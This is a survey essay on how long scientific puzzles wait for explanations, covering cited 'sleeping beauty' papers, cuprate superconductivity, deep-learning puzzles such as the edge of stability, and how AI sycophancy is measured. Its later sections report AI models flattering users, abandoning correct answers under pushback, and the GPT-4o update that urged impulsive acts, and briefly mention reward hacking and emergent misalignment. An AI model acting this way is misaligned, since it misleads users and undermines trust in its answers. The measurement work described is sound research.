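In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues searched 22 million papers using a score called the beauty coefficient. They plot a paper's citations for each year and draw a straight line from its year of publication to its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divide the paper's shortfall from the line by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The score is the sum of these numbers. A paper with no citations until it gets 40 in its fiftieth year scores 980. If it gets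 them in its fifth year instead, it scores 80. A paper whose citations climb steadily scores 0.

The scores form a continuous range with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so how common sleeping beauties are depends on where the cutoff is set. The vast majority of papers have low scores. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points is among the 15 highest scorers, and it awoke in 2002. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete awoke in 1994. For about 80 percent of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

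Few of these papers resemble Mendel's, however. Many of the top 15 contain a method, a formula or a recipe that later researchers happened to need. One is a 1958 procedure for making graphite oxide, which began to be cited heavily in 2007 as interest in graphene grew. It did not explain a puzzle that other researchers were still struggling with.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, studied delayed recognition for more than two decades and came to doubt that it mattered much. In 2004 he and Wolfgang Glänzel looked at about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found an exception in Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition. Others had cited it only 10 times by 2004, and it began to attract attention three years later.

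Garfield and Glänzel may well be right about typical papers, but citations are a poor way to find out how many good theories lie unread, because they can't distinguish a correct theory that nobody has noticed from a bad one that was rightly ignored. This is censoring again, and waiting longer does not help much. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the probability of awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. A citation also doesn't prove that anyone took up the theory, as the early mentions of Mendel's paper show.

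### Phenomena that still have no accepted theory

The one exception in Schindler's list shows how a wait can continue in a mature science. Some cuprates, which are compounds with layers of copper and oxygen, superconduct at temperatures too high for the standard theory of 1957 to explain. In that theory, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first of these superconductors in 1986. Philip Anderson soon proposed an explanation, but physicists now widely regard it as not fully adequate. Schindler still includes the discovery among his 19, although its true wait has reached 40 years and nobody knows when it will end.

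Physicists have plenty of data on these materials. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify nearly 18,000 of the most-cited papers on superconductivity. They found 5,446 that gave at least some support to one or more of nine mechanisms, with an average of 1.8 mechanisms per paper. Some of this spread does not reflect disagreement, because the papers also cover ordinary superconductors, for which the 1957 theory works. But Cheng and colleagues report no broad consensus on high-temperature superconductors, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the materials and to scattered, indirect claims.

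Physicists even have a good empirical law. In many cuprates, the electrical resistivity *ρ* of the normal, non-superconducting state depends on the temperature *T* as

*ρ* = *AT* + *BT*².

Changing the chemical composition changes the number of charge carriers and the constant *A*. On one side of the range of compositions where cuprates superconduct, the temperature at which superconductivity begins is proportional to *A*, and superconductivity disappears when *A* does. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, proposes this relation as the key test for any theory. A successful theory would also need to explain why superconductivity is most robust near one particular composition. Bathinda reviews three main schools of thought and concludes that none has passed the test.

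Researchers are still working on more basic questions too. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family*, review why the superconducting temperature in one group of cuprates rises as the number of copper-oxide layers goes from one to three, and find no settled answer. The Simons Foundation's article *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (October 2026) describes new work on a state of matter that competes with superconductivity. Hiroi (2026), in *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, calls the present understanding fragmented but expects the eventual explanation to be fairly simple, which may be right, though even a simple theory can take decades to find.

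General anaesthesia has waited much longer. William Morton publicly demonstrated surgery under ether in 1846. Perkins-McVey (2026), in *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia*, recounts that Ernst von Bibra and Emil Harless published a theory in 1847. After giving animals ether, they had found less fat than usual in the brain and more in the liver, so they supposed that ether dissolved fat out of the brain. A list of waits compiled in 1850 could therefore have recorded this one as a single year.

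Later researchers replaced that theory with other accounts based on fats, then on proteins, and most recently on circuits of nerve cells. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Windows to Consciousness* that more than 300 million patients receive general anaesthesia each year, although the precise way it affects consciousness remains unclear. They pooled six studies with 97 participants and found that anaesthesia weakens communication between the front and back of the brain. Researchers still don't know whether this weakening causes unconsciousness, and one analysis of monkey recordings found stronger coupling between two such regions under anaesthesia. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* adds that researchers do not know which of the drugs' molecular targets matter most.

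Unexplained effects are normal in psychology. The philosopher Robert Cummins has argued that most of what psychologists call laws are effects, which describe what people do and still need explaining. Slime Mold Time Mold gives the example of personality research. When many people rate themselves or others on long lists of adjectives, a statistical technique called factor analysis often sorts the ratings into five groups, one of which psychologists call agreeableness. The grouping is a real finding, but it does not explain why some people are more agreeable than others. Similarly, people remember a telephone number better when it is split into chunks, but this does not explain how the brain stores the number.

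Slime Mold Time Mold goes too far in describing psychology as almost entirely without mechanisms. For example, three kinds of light-sensitive cell in the eye explain why people can match nearly any colour by mixing three lights. But the general complaint is fair. Most effects in psychology are still unexplained, so a count of prizes or solved problems would miss them.

### Which past cases resemble alignment

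A reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one. Schindler's discoveries would suit alignment if its researchers already had a well-tested general theory and only had to work out how it applied to sycophancy. The conjectures would suit a precisely stated mathematical question about learning algorithms. Neither condition holds for alignment's main phenomena, and citation records measure something else, the uptake of papers.

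The best reference class for alignment is the set of effects that people reported in fields without an accepted basic theory, whether or not anyone has explained them since. Much of psychology belongs in it. Sycophancy in AI models is like agreeableness in people, in that both are behavioural tendencies that researchers detect with tests. Nobody seems to have made a proper count for this class. A historian could start one by listing every effect in a psychology textbook from 1950, which would avoid choosing cases by their outcome, and checking which effects now have an accepted explanation. The result might still be too pessimistic for alignment, because researchers can copy and rerun an AI model but not a person's mind.

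Without such a count, people tend to rely on the cases they have heard of. Famous long waits make the typical wait look too long, because a century of puzzlement helped make them famous. Prize-winning discoveries have the opposite effect, because the committee rarely awards a prize before someone has an explanation. Averaging the two would not cancel the errors, since nobody knows how large either one is. The famous cases also give too optimistic a picture in one respect, because all of those waits eventually ended.

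Even the prizes give less reason for optimism about a phenomenon that has already gone years without an explanation. Alignment researchers have listed reward hacking as a problem since at least 2016, so it is unlike the roughly half of Schindler's observation-first cases that were explained quickly. The rest took about 27 years on average. Nine cases are too few for a forecast, but they are a better guide to reward hacking than the median of 1 year.

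## How quickly puzzles about neural networks have been explained

The closest comparison for alignment is machine learning researchers' record of explaining puzzles in their own field. The record is short, but alignment researchers study the same kind of system and can use the same tools.

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. In gradient descent, the basic method, a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate controls how far they move.

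### Seven puzzles and their present state

In 2013 researchers described adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to see but enough to make a network confidently misclassify them. Another puzzle is double descent. Classical statistics suggested that a model with too many adjustable values would do badly on new examples, but this error rises only until the model is just big enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Neural collapse happens late in the training of classifiers. The network's internal representations of each class, such as cats, shrink toward a single point, and these points end up equally far apart.

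*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of these puzzles, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen) reviews several of them more sceptically. The table gives the status of each puzzle.

| Phenomenon | First clear report | Empirical law | Best explanation so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | None of general scope | Several rivals, none accepted | When they occur and how to prevent them |
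| Scaling laws | 2017 | Loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation | Several, mostly based on the structure of the data | What sets the exponents |
| Edge of stability | 2018 in part, 2021 in full | Sharpness settles near 2/(learning rate) | Self-stabilisation (2022) and the central flow (2024) | Why sharpness rises at all, and what happens with small batches |
| Double descent | 2019, with precursors around 1990 | Error peaks where the model can just fit its data | Calculations for linearised networks (2019–2020) | Practical guidance for realistic networks |
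| Neural collapse | 2020 | Class averages end up equally far apart | Lowest-loss arrangement in a simplified model (2021) | How the classes separate layer by layer |
| Learning-rate transfer | 2022 | With the right scaling, the best rate hardly changes with width | Theory of infinitely wide networks (2021) | Why it works so well at ordinary widths |
| Grokking | 2022 | None of general scope | Detailed mechanisms for modular arithmetic (2023) | When it happens in large models |

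Theorists had partial explanations of double descent, neural collapse and grokking within about a year of the first prominent report of each. But adversarial examples have gone 13 years without an accepted explanation, and scaling laws have gone 9. Modern deep learning is too young to contain a puzzle that took 30 years to solve, so we would see this pattern even if most puzzles took decades.

The waits would also be longer under a stricter standard of explanation. For example, the 2021 account of neural collapse shows that evenly spaced points give the lowest loss if the network can put its representations anywhere, but not how a real network gets them there.

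Scaling laws are in roughly the same position as Balmer's formula before Bohr explained it. In their simplest form, the loss is *A* × *N*^(−α), where *N* is the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation, and *A* and α are constants. If α is 0.1, a tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. Developers use such formulas to forecast the loss of a large model before they train it. But according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict α in realistic settings, so researchers fit it to the data, as Balmer fitted his constant. Nguyen adds that researchers are still revising the exact form of the laws.

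With learning-rate transfer, the theory came before the observation, as it did with the Higgs boson. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, so a rate that works on a narrow network may fail on a wide one. Theorists wrote the rate as *η*₀ × width^*c* and asked which exponents *c* would keep training well behaved and let internal representations keep changing as the width goes to infinity. With the exponents they found, a developer can tune *η*₀ on a narrow network, which costs less to train, and reuse it on a wide one. In an interview with Imbue, the company that supported the survey, Jamie Simon compared this to testing a small model of a bridge, which helps only if the engineer knows how strength changes with size. The theory is useful in practice, but it strictly applies only to extremely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works on real ones.

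### Why training settles at the edge of stability

The edge of stability has the most detailed explanation of the seven, and it starts from a simple calculation. Suppose the loss is a valley with one adjustable weight *x*, so that loss = ½*Sx*². The sharpness *S* measures how steeply the valley curves. The slope at *x* is *Sx*, so with learning rate *η*, one step of gradient descent changes *x* to

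*x* − *ηSx* = (1 − *ηS*)*x*.

If *η* is 0.01 and *S* is 190, each step multiplies *x* by −0.9, so the weight jumps across the valley but lands closer to the bottom. If *S* is 210, each step multiplies *x* by −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the bottom as it started. The threshold is *S* = 2/*η*, which is 200 here. A network has many weights, so its sharpness is the curvature in the direction that curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives).

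Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually does not stay below 2/*η* during training. Textbook analyses had assumed that it does, and that this is why training works. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness climbed to 200, or 2/*η*, and the weights began to bounce across the valley in ever larger jumps. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training should then have diverged, but the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

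The same thing happened with other networks and learning rates. When the experimenters cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately began climbing again and stopped at its new limit. They could avoid the effect by using very small steps, but this made training much slower. In one large image network trained this way, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

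Other researchers had seen parts of this before. In 2018 Lei Wu and colleagues published a table in which the sharpness at the end of training was close to 2/*η*, and in 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues more or less conjectured the whole pattern. The wait for an explanation began in 2018 or 2021, depending on how complete a report must be to count as the first.

Explanations began to appear in 2022. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves in the same way and analysed it rigorously. That year Alex Damian and colleagues also found a mechanism that could apply to networks in general. Let *w* be the average position of the weights, *u* the direction of greatest curvature, and *x* the distance the weights have bounced from *w* along *u*. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect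 to all the weights, the slope of the loss *L* at the bounced position is approximately

∇*L* + *xSu* + ½*x*²∇*S*.

The middle term changes sign whenever *x* does, which produces the bouncing. Textbook analyses leave out the last term. It contains *x*², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so it always pushes the weights toward lower sharpness, and it pushes harder when the bounces are bigger. When the sharpness passes 2/*η*, the bounces grow until they bring the sharpness back down, and then they shrink.

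This cycle is hard to follow in detail, especially when the network bounces in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, published at a conference in 2025, averaged over the bounces instead. The average of *x* is zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of *x*² is not zero. Calling it σ², they obtained a smooth path for the weights, the central flow:

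d*w*/d*t* = −*η*(∇*L* + ½σ²∇*S*).

The weights therefore move downhill on the loss, with an added penalty on sharpness. To find σ², the researchers used the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/*η*. Only one value of σ² makes the penalty exactly cancel the tendency to rise:

σ² = 2⟨∇*S*, −∇*L*⟩ / ‖∇*S*‖².

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, so the top line measures how strongly moving downhill on the loss increases the sharpness.

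The loss ½*yx*² − 0.01*y* illustrates the formula. It describes a valley that slopes gently down as *y* increases, with sides that get steeper. On the valley floor, where *x* = 0, the sharpness is *y*. Each step increases *y* by *η*(0.01 − ½*x*²), so *y* rises as long as *x* is small. Once *y* passes 2/*η*, the bounces across the valley grow, and *y* stops rising on average when *x*² averages 0.02. The formula gives the same value, 2 × 0.01/1² = 0.02.

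The theory did well in tests on six kinds of network, including image classifiers and transformers, the type behind most chatbots. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout training, while the ordinary smooth path, without the penalty, drifted away. The theory also predicted the size of the bounces, although nobody had adjusted σ² to fit them. These results are better evidence than a close fit to the loss curve alone.

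### What the explanation assumes

The 2024 derivation is informal and assumes, from observation, that sharpness stops rising at 2/*η*. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gave it a firmer basis by showing that the central flow emerges when the valley's sides are much steeper than its floor. But Berthier also had to assume the limit on sharpness, found artificial cases in which that limit fails, and describes the results as well-supported conjectures, not theorems.

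The 2024 account also left out momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries over part of each previous step. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended it in November 2026 to momentum and to Adam, a widely used training method. They also connected it with a rival model, rod flow, which follows the midpoint of two successive positions and the distance between them. Both models follow from one function of the two positions *w* and *w*′:

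*L*(*w*) + *L*(*w*′) − ‖*w* − *w*′‖²/(2*η*).

This function is flat exactly where gradient descent either stays at one point or jumps back and forth between two. Averaging over single bounces gives rod flow, and also averaging over the slower rise and fall of the sharpness gives the central flow. Another rival, *Edge Flow* (2026), reproduces the way sharpness first overshoots its limit, which the central flow smooths out. Theorists in this area now seem to be refining a shared explanation, as theorists usually do once their field has a paradigm.

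A larger gap is that nobody knows why sharpness rises in ordinary networks. The 2021 paper named this progressive sharpening but didn't explain it, and the 2024 paper deliberately left it aside. Theorists have since proved that it occurs in networks with only linear layers, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for one tiny classifier under narrow starting conditions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) traces one form of it to uneven noise in the training labels, but its model cannot explain the edge of stability.

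Even the regularity has exceptions. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness did not rise when the learning rate was high enough to hold it below its starting value. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that sharpness in networks trained on adversarial examples rises at first, then oscillates with a downward trend.

In practice, developers calculate each training step from a small random batch of examples instead of the full set, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at any fixed value. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) tracks a related quantity, batch sharpness, which reached a plateau and usually started to climb again when the experimenters raised the stability limit. So something similar probably happens in practical training, but the 2024 equations don't cover it.

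The wait for an explanation was one to four years if it ended with the 2022 mechanism. Progressive sharpening, which Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured by 2020, still has no explanation after six years.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that results like these are the beginnings of a theory of deep learning. They call it learning mechanics, because it would describe how training moves the weights much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. They offer five lines of evidence:

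- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, they can sometimes calculate the whole course of training. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.
- Networks become easier to analyse as their size goes to infinity, just as theorists can describe a gas without following each molecule. Scaling the final layer by 1/√width leaves the internal representations almost fixed during training, while scaling it by 1/width lets them change.
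- Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, such as the loss and the sharpness.
- Researchers can separate the effects of different training settings. For example, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the result nearly unchanged.
- Networks with different designs often behave alike. Some image generators produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

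Researchers have reported that networks trained on images and networks trained on text develop similar internal representations. This evidence that networks are alike is weaker than it looks, because the finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity, as Simon and colleagues concede. Early thermometer makers had much the same difficulty with measurement.

Their strongest argument is that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient (the slopes that determine each training step), and knows exactly the rule that updates the weights. They argue that a theory is hard to find because networks are complex, not because they are hidden from view. This differs from crystallography before X-rays, when no one could observe how the atoms in a crystal were arranged.

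But recording everything doesn't show which quantities matter. Fraunhofer could concentrate on the positions of spectral lines, whereas for a neural network, as Nguyen points out, it is often unclear whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. Outside researchers also cannot inspect the weights of most leading commercial models. Even with full access, computing the central flow takes so much computation that the paper introducing it tests it only on small networks.

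Sceptics also point out that theorists have worked on neural networks for decades without finding a general theory, and that the networks they understand best are much simpler than a chatbot. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually took several decades to develop, that researchers now have far more to observe, and that theories of small parts are already useful. They admit that building up to language models will take considerable time. All fourteen of them work on such theories, so they are not neutral judges of the prospects, and one of them, Jeremy Cohen, led the work on the edge of stability. Still, learning-rate transfer and the central flow have passed quantitative tests, which most young theories have not.

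### Alchemy and steam engines

Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, was much more critical in December 2017. Accepting an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made useful discoveries in metallurgy and glass-making, he said, but their theories were bad. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a technique that makes training faster. People said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but Rahimi complained that nobody had properly established what this was or why reducing it should help.

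Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected within days. He thought it would be dangerous to abandon methods that worked just because theory could not yet explain them. He said that engineering often comes before theory, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples.

The two men agreed that practice had run ahead of theory. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this to the 1980s, when early AI projects had disappointed their funders. The US government steered the field toward benchmarks, which are standard tests of how accurately a system predicts. Researchers could then make measurable progress without settling their theoretical disagreements.

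LeCun was right that the steam engine came before its theory, but the length of the wait is not encouraging. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and Rudolf Clausius put it on a sound basis in 1850.

| Counting from | To Carnot (1824) | To Clausius (1850) |
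|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine (1712) | 112 years | 138 years |
| Watt's patent (1769) | 55 years | 81 years |

Carnot showed that the greatest share of heat an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures it runs between. He still believed in caloric, as Laplace had in 1821, and few people noticed his book for a decade. So the steam engine is evidence that useful technology can come before theory, and that theory can take a century.

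The telescope, by contrast, was explained quickly. Dutch spectacle-makers were offering telescopes by 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained how their lenses work in 1611. Kepler could use an existing geometry of light rays, whereas Carnot had to work out what an engine's limits depended on. Learning-rate transfer looks more like the telescope case, because theorists already had the mathematics of very wide networks. It is unclear whether anyone has comparable mathematics for sycophancy.

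### Why a theory of training may not explain misbehaviour

Engineers could use Carnot's theory to calculate how much work they could get from heat, but not to predict when a boiler would burst, which depended on factors such as corrosion and the quality of the iron. In 1865, fifteen years after Clausius's paper, boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than a thousand people.

A theory of training could leave a similar gap. Suppose the central flow perfectly predicted a chatbot's final weights. Its developers already have those weights once training is over, and they still cannot tell from them whether the chatbot will flatter its users. To tell that, they would also need to know how the weights produce answers to questions that were not in the training data.

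The central flow applies to any smooth enough loss, whatever the network is learning. If one chatbot were trained on ratings from people who reward agreement and another on ratings from people who reward accuracy, the same equation would describe both, and they would differ only in the loss. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box and say that their theory doesn't show how the penalty on sharpness affects what a network learns.

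An average loss can also hide rare behaviour that matters. If a chatbot gives a dishonest answer once in 1,000 questions, and each such answer adds 1 to the loss on that question, the average loss rises by only 0.001. Researchers could use a scaling law to predict the average very well and still not foresee the dishonesty.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics, their own theory, farthest from psychology. They list ten open questions that they expect it to answer in the next decade, and none is about honesty or any other trait of a model's character. Researchers found by experiment, not from a theory of training, that narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment.

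A theory of training could still help indirectly. If networks learn the strongest patterns first, and agreement with the rater is a stronger pattern in the ratings than accuracy, a chatbot might become agreeable before it becomes accurate. Researchers could test this by varying the strength of each pattern and seeing which the network learns first. Before doing so, they would need good measures of agreement and accuracy, which are harder to define than sharpness.

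Of the seven puzzles in the table, adversarial examples are the most like misbehaviour, since the network does the wrong thing on inputs its designers did not anticipate. They have also gone the longest without an accepted explanation. One case can't establish a rule, but it is a reason not to expect sycophancy to be explained as quickly as the edge of stability was.

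## What present tests of sycophancy measure

Anyone can test a chatbot for sycophancy by telling it something false and seeing whether it agrees, which makes sycophancy look easier to measure than most alignment phenomena. Researchers have run tests like this since 2022 and have found sycophancy in models from all the leading developers. But two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, and experts disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

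### The record since 2022

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published one of the first measurements of sycophancy. They gave models multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and AI research, each preceded by an imaginary user's self-description, such as that of a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science at MIT. They counted how often the model's answer matched the user's view. Their largest model's answers matched it more than 90 percent of the time on the philosophy and AI research questions.

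In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots on less artificial tasks. In one, the user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. In another, the user's suggestion of a wrong answer lowered a chatbot's accuracy by as much as 27 percent. The chatbots also gave a text more favourable feedback if the user claimed to like it.

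The best-known case of sycophancy came to light outside any test. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

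OpenAI had plenty of data before the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. The testers were right that something was wrong, although they had mostly worried about tone and style and had not identified the problem as sycophancy.

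Newer measurements give very different rates, depending on what they count. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and ran an automatic classifier on those in which people asked for personal guidance (results quoted in Willison, 2026). *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counted replies that praise users more than their contributions deserve. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) gave 11 models exam questions with a note that a user "who is usually correct" believed a particular wrong answer.

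| What the test counts | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in requests for personal guidance | Claude | 9% |
| The same, on relationships | Claude | 25% |
| The same, on spirituality | Claude | 38% |
| Excessive praise | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% |
| Excessive praise | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% |
| Following a user's wrong answer | 11 models together | 45.5% |

Sycophancy rates also vary with the setting. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to the user's message, the rate of excessive praise from a third model, Qwen3 30B, rose from 20.4 to 37.7 percent. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's data, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of the others. This doesn't prove that pushback causes sycophancy, because people may push back more often on the subjects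 where Claude is already most sycophantic.

### One test and two rankings

In a common test, a user states a wrong view, and the tester compares the model's answer with the one it gives when nobody states a view. The score is the change between the two answers, which testers can calculate in more than one way.

Suppose testers ask two models the same 100 questions, first with no view in the prompt and then with a wrong one. For simplicity, assume that neither model changes a wrong answer to a right one.

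| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with no view stated | 90 | 50 |
| Right answers after a wrong view | 72 | 38 |
| Drop in accuracy | 18 points | 12 points |
| Share of right answers lost | 18/90 = 20% | 12/50 = 24% |

Model A is more sycophantic when measured by the drop in accuracy, but less sycophantic when measured by the share of right answers lost. Both measures are reasonable. The drop in accuracy measures how much worse the answers a user gets are when the question includes a wrong view. The share of right answers lost is better for judging how firmly a model keeps to the answers it would otherwise give, because it accounts for Model A having had more right answers to lose.

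Both rules also miss sycophancy when a model that was already wrong switches to the user's wrong answer. If Model B did this on 15 questions and Model A on 2, B would have switched to the user's answer 27 times in all and A 20 times, making B more sycophantic by that count.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the user's view. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so an answer can change when someone asks the same question again. If Model A lost 5 right answers when the questions were repeated without the user's view, that view would account for only about 13 of the 18. A test needs this comparison to separate sycophancy from ordinary unreliability.

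Agreeing with a user can also be sensible, because what a user believes is evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives its own answer a 60 percent chance of being right, and users who state a view are right 70 percent of the time. After the user names the other answer, its probability is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28/0.46, or 61 percent.

The model should switch. If it had been 95 percent sure of its own answer, the same calculation would give the user's answer only an 11 percent chance of being right, and switching would be a mistake. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and colleagues to count as sycophancy only the shift beyond what such a calculation justifies. This would improve many tests, but someone has to decide how reliable the users are. Mehta's note to the models described the user as usually correct. That is a fair reason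 to give the user's answer some weight, so the 45.5 percent probably overstates the sycophancy.

### Disputes over the word

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies from 2022 to 2024 and identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy: describing a user, asking "Are you sure?", inserting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false statement, and having a second language model judge the replies. None of the studies measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues criticize this omission and would call what the studies measured "agreeableness bias" instead.

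Later work has met much of this complaint. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The final scale has eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In one of the studies, chatbots told to agree and flatter scored an average of 4.09 out of 5, and chatbots told to challenge the user scored 2.70.

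People are good at noticing flattery but poor at noticing false agreement. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may take a chatbot's agreement for good sense, and users in OpenAI's trial liked the update that the company later withdrew. Readers in one study trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious but more when it seemed excited to talk. Researchers can test whether a chatbot gives up a correct answer without asking people how they perceive it.

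Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale, and concluded that automated raters can do what people do. But people saw only slightly more excitement in the sycophantic chatbots than in the others (3.93 against 3.51), while GPT-4 scored them 4.92 against 2.76. GPT-4's scores differed by about this much or more on all three groups of statements, so it may not have distinguished between the groups as people did.

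Another objection is that many tests count agreement itself as sycophancy, even though agreeing with someone who is right, or comforting someone who is upset, does no harm. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) describe sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between "social alignment", such as politeness and empathy, and "epistemic integrity", which means keeping to the evidence and correcting mistakes. They call a reply sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply less sound.

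In one of their examples, a user says that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is clear enough for a top conference. A reply that mentions the introduction's strengths and suggests checking it again is acceptable. A reply that the advisor is probably too cautious is sycophantic, because nothing supports it. Li and colleagues then sort the sycophantic replies in three ways:

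- **Target:** a factual claim, a judgement or a feeling.
- **Mechanism:** open agreement, building on a doubtful premise, excessive praise or comfort, or changing position under pressure.
- **Severity:** low, medium or high, depending on how badly the reply distorts the truth and what could follow from it.

This definition is sensible and handles the harmless cases well, but its third condition is hard to apply because raters must decide when a reply has become less sound. In a pilot, three people applied the definition to 48 items. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb treats 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had expressed anything for the chatbot to align with, though this should be easier to judge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some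 researchers would rather define sycophancy by factual accuracy, because it is easier to check.

Experts don't agree on the boundary either. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours are. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.96, but the reliability of a single expert was only 0.184. The two figures are consistent, because if one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

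*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.96.

The order of the 24 behaviours would probably stay much the same with another 106 experts, even though any two experts might disagree a lot. Averaging thermometer readings gives an estimate of lead's melting point because the readings scatter around one true value. If the experts have different concepts in mind, their average may be just as stable without estimating any one true value.

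### One phenomenon or several

Psychologists' methods for checking construct validity, or whether a test measures the property it is named for, suggest a way to tell whether sycophancy is one phenomenon or several. If it is one, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. Scores on those tests should correlate more closely with each other than with politeness or lack of knowledge, and training that reduces one form of sycophancy should reduce the others. If it is several, the rankings should differ, and training that reduces one form should often leave the others unchanged.

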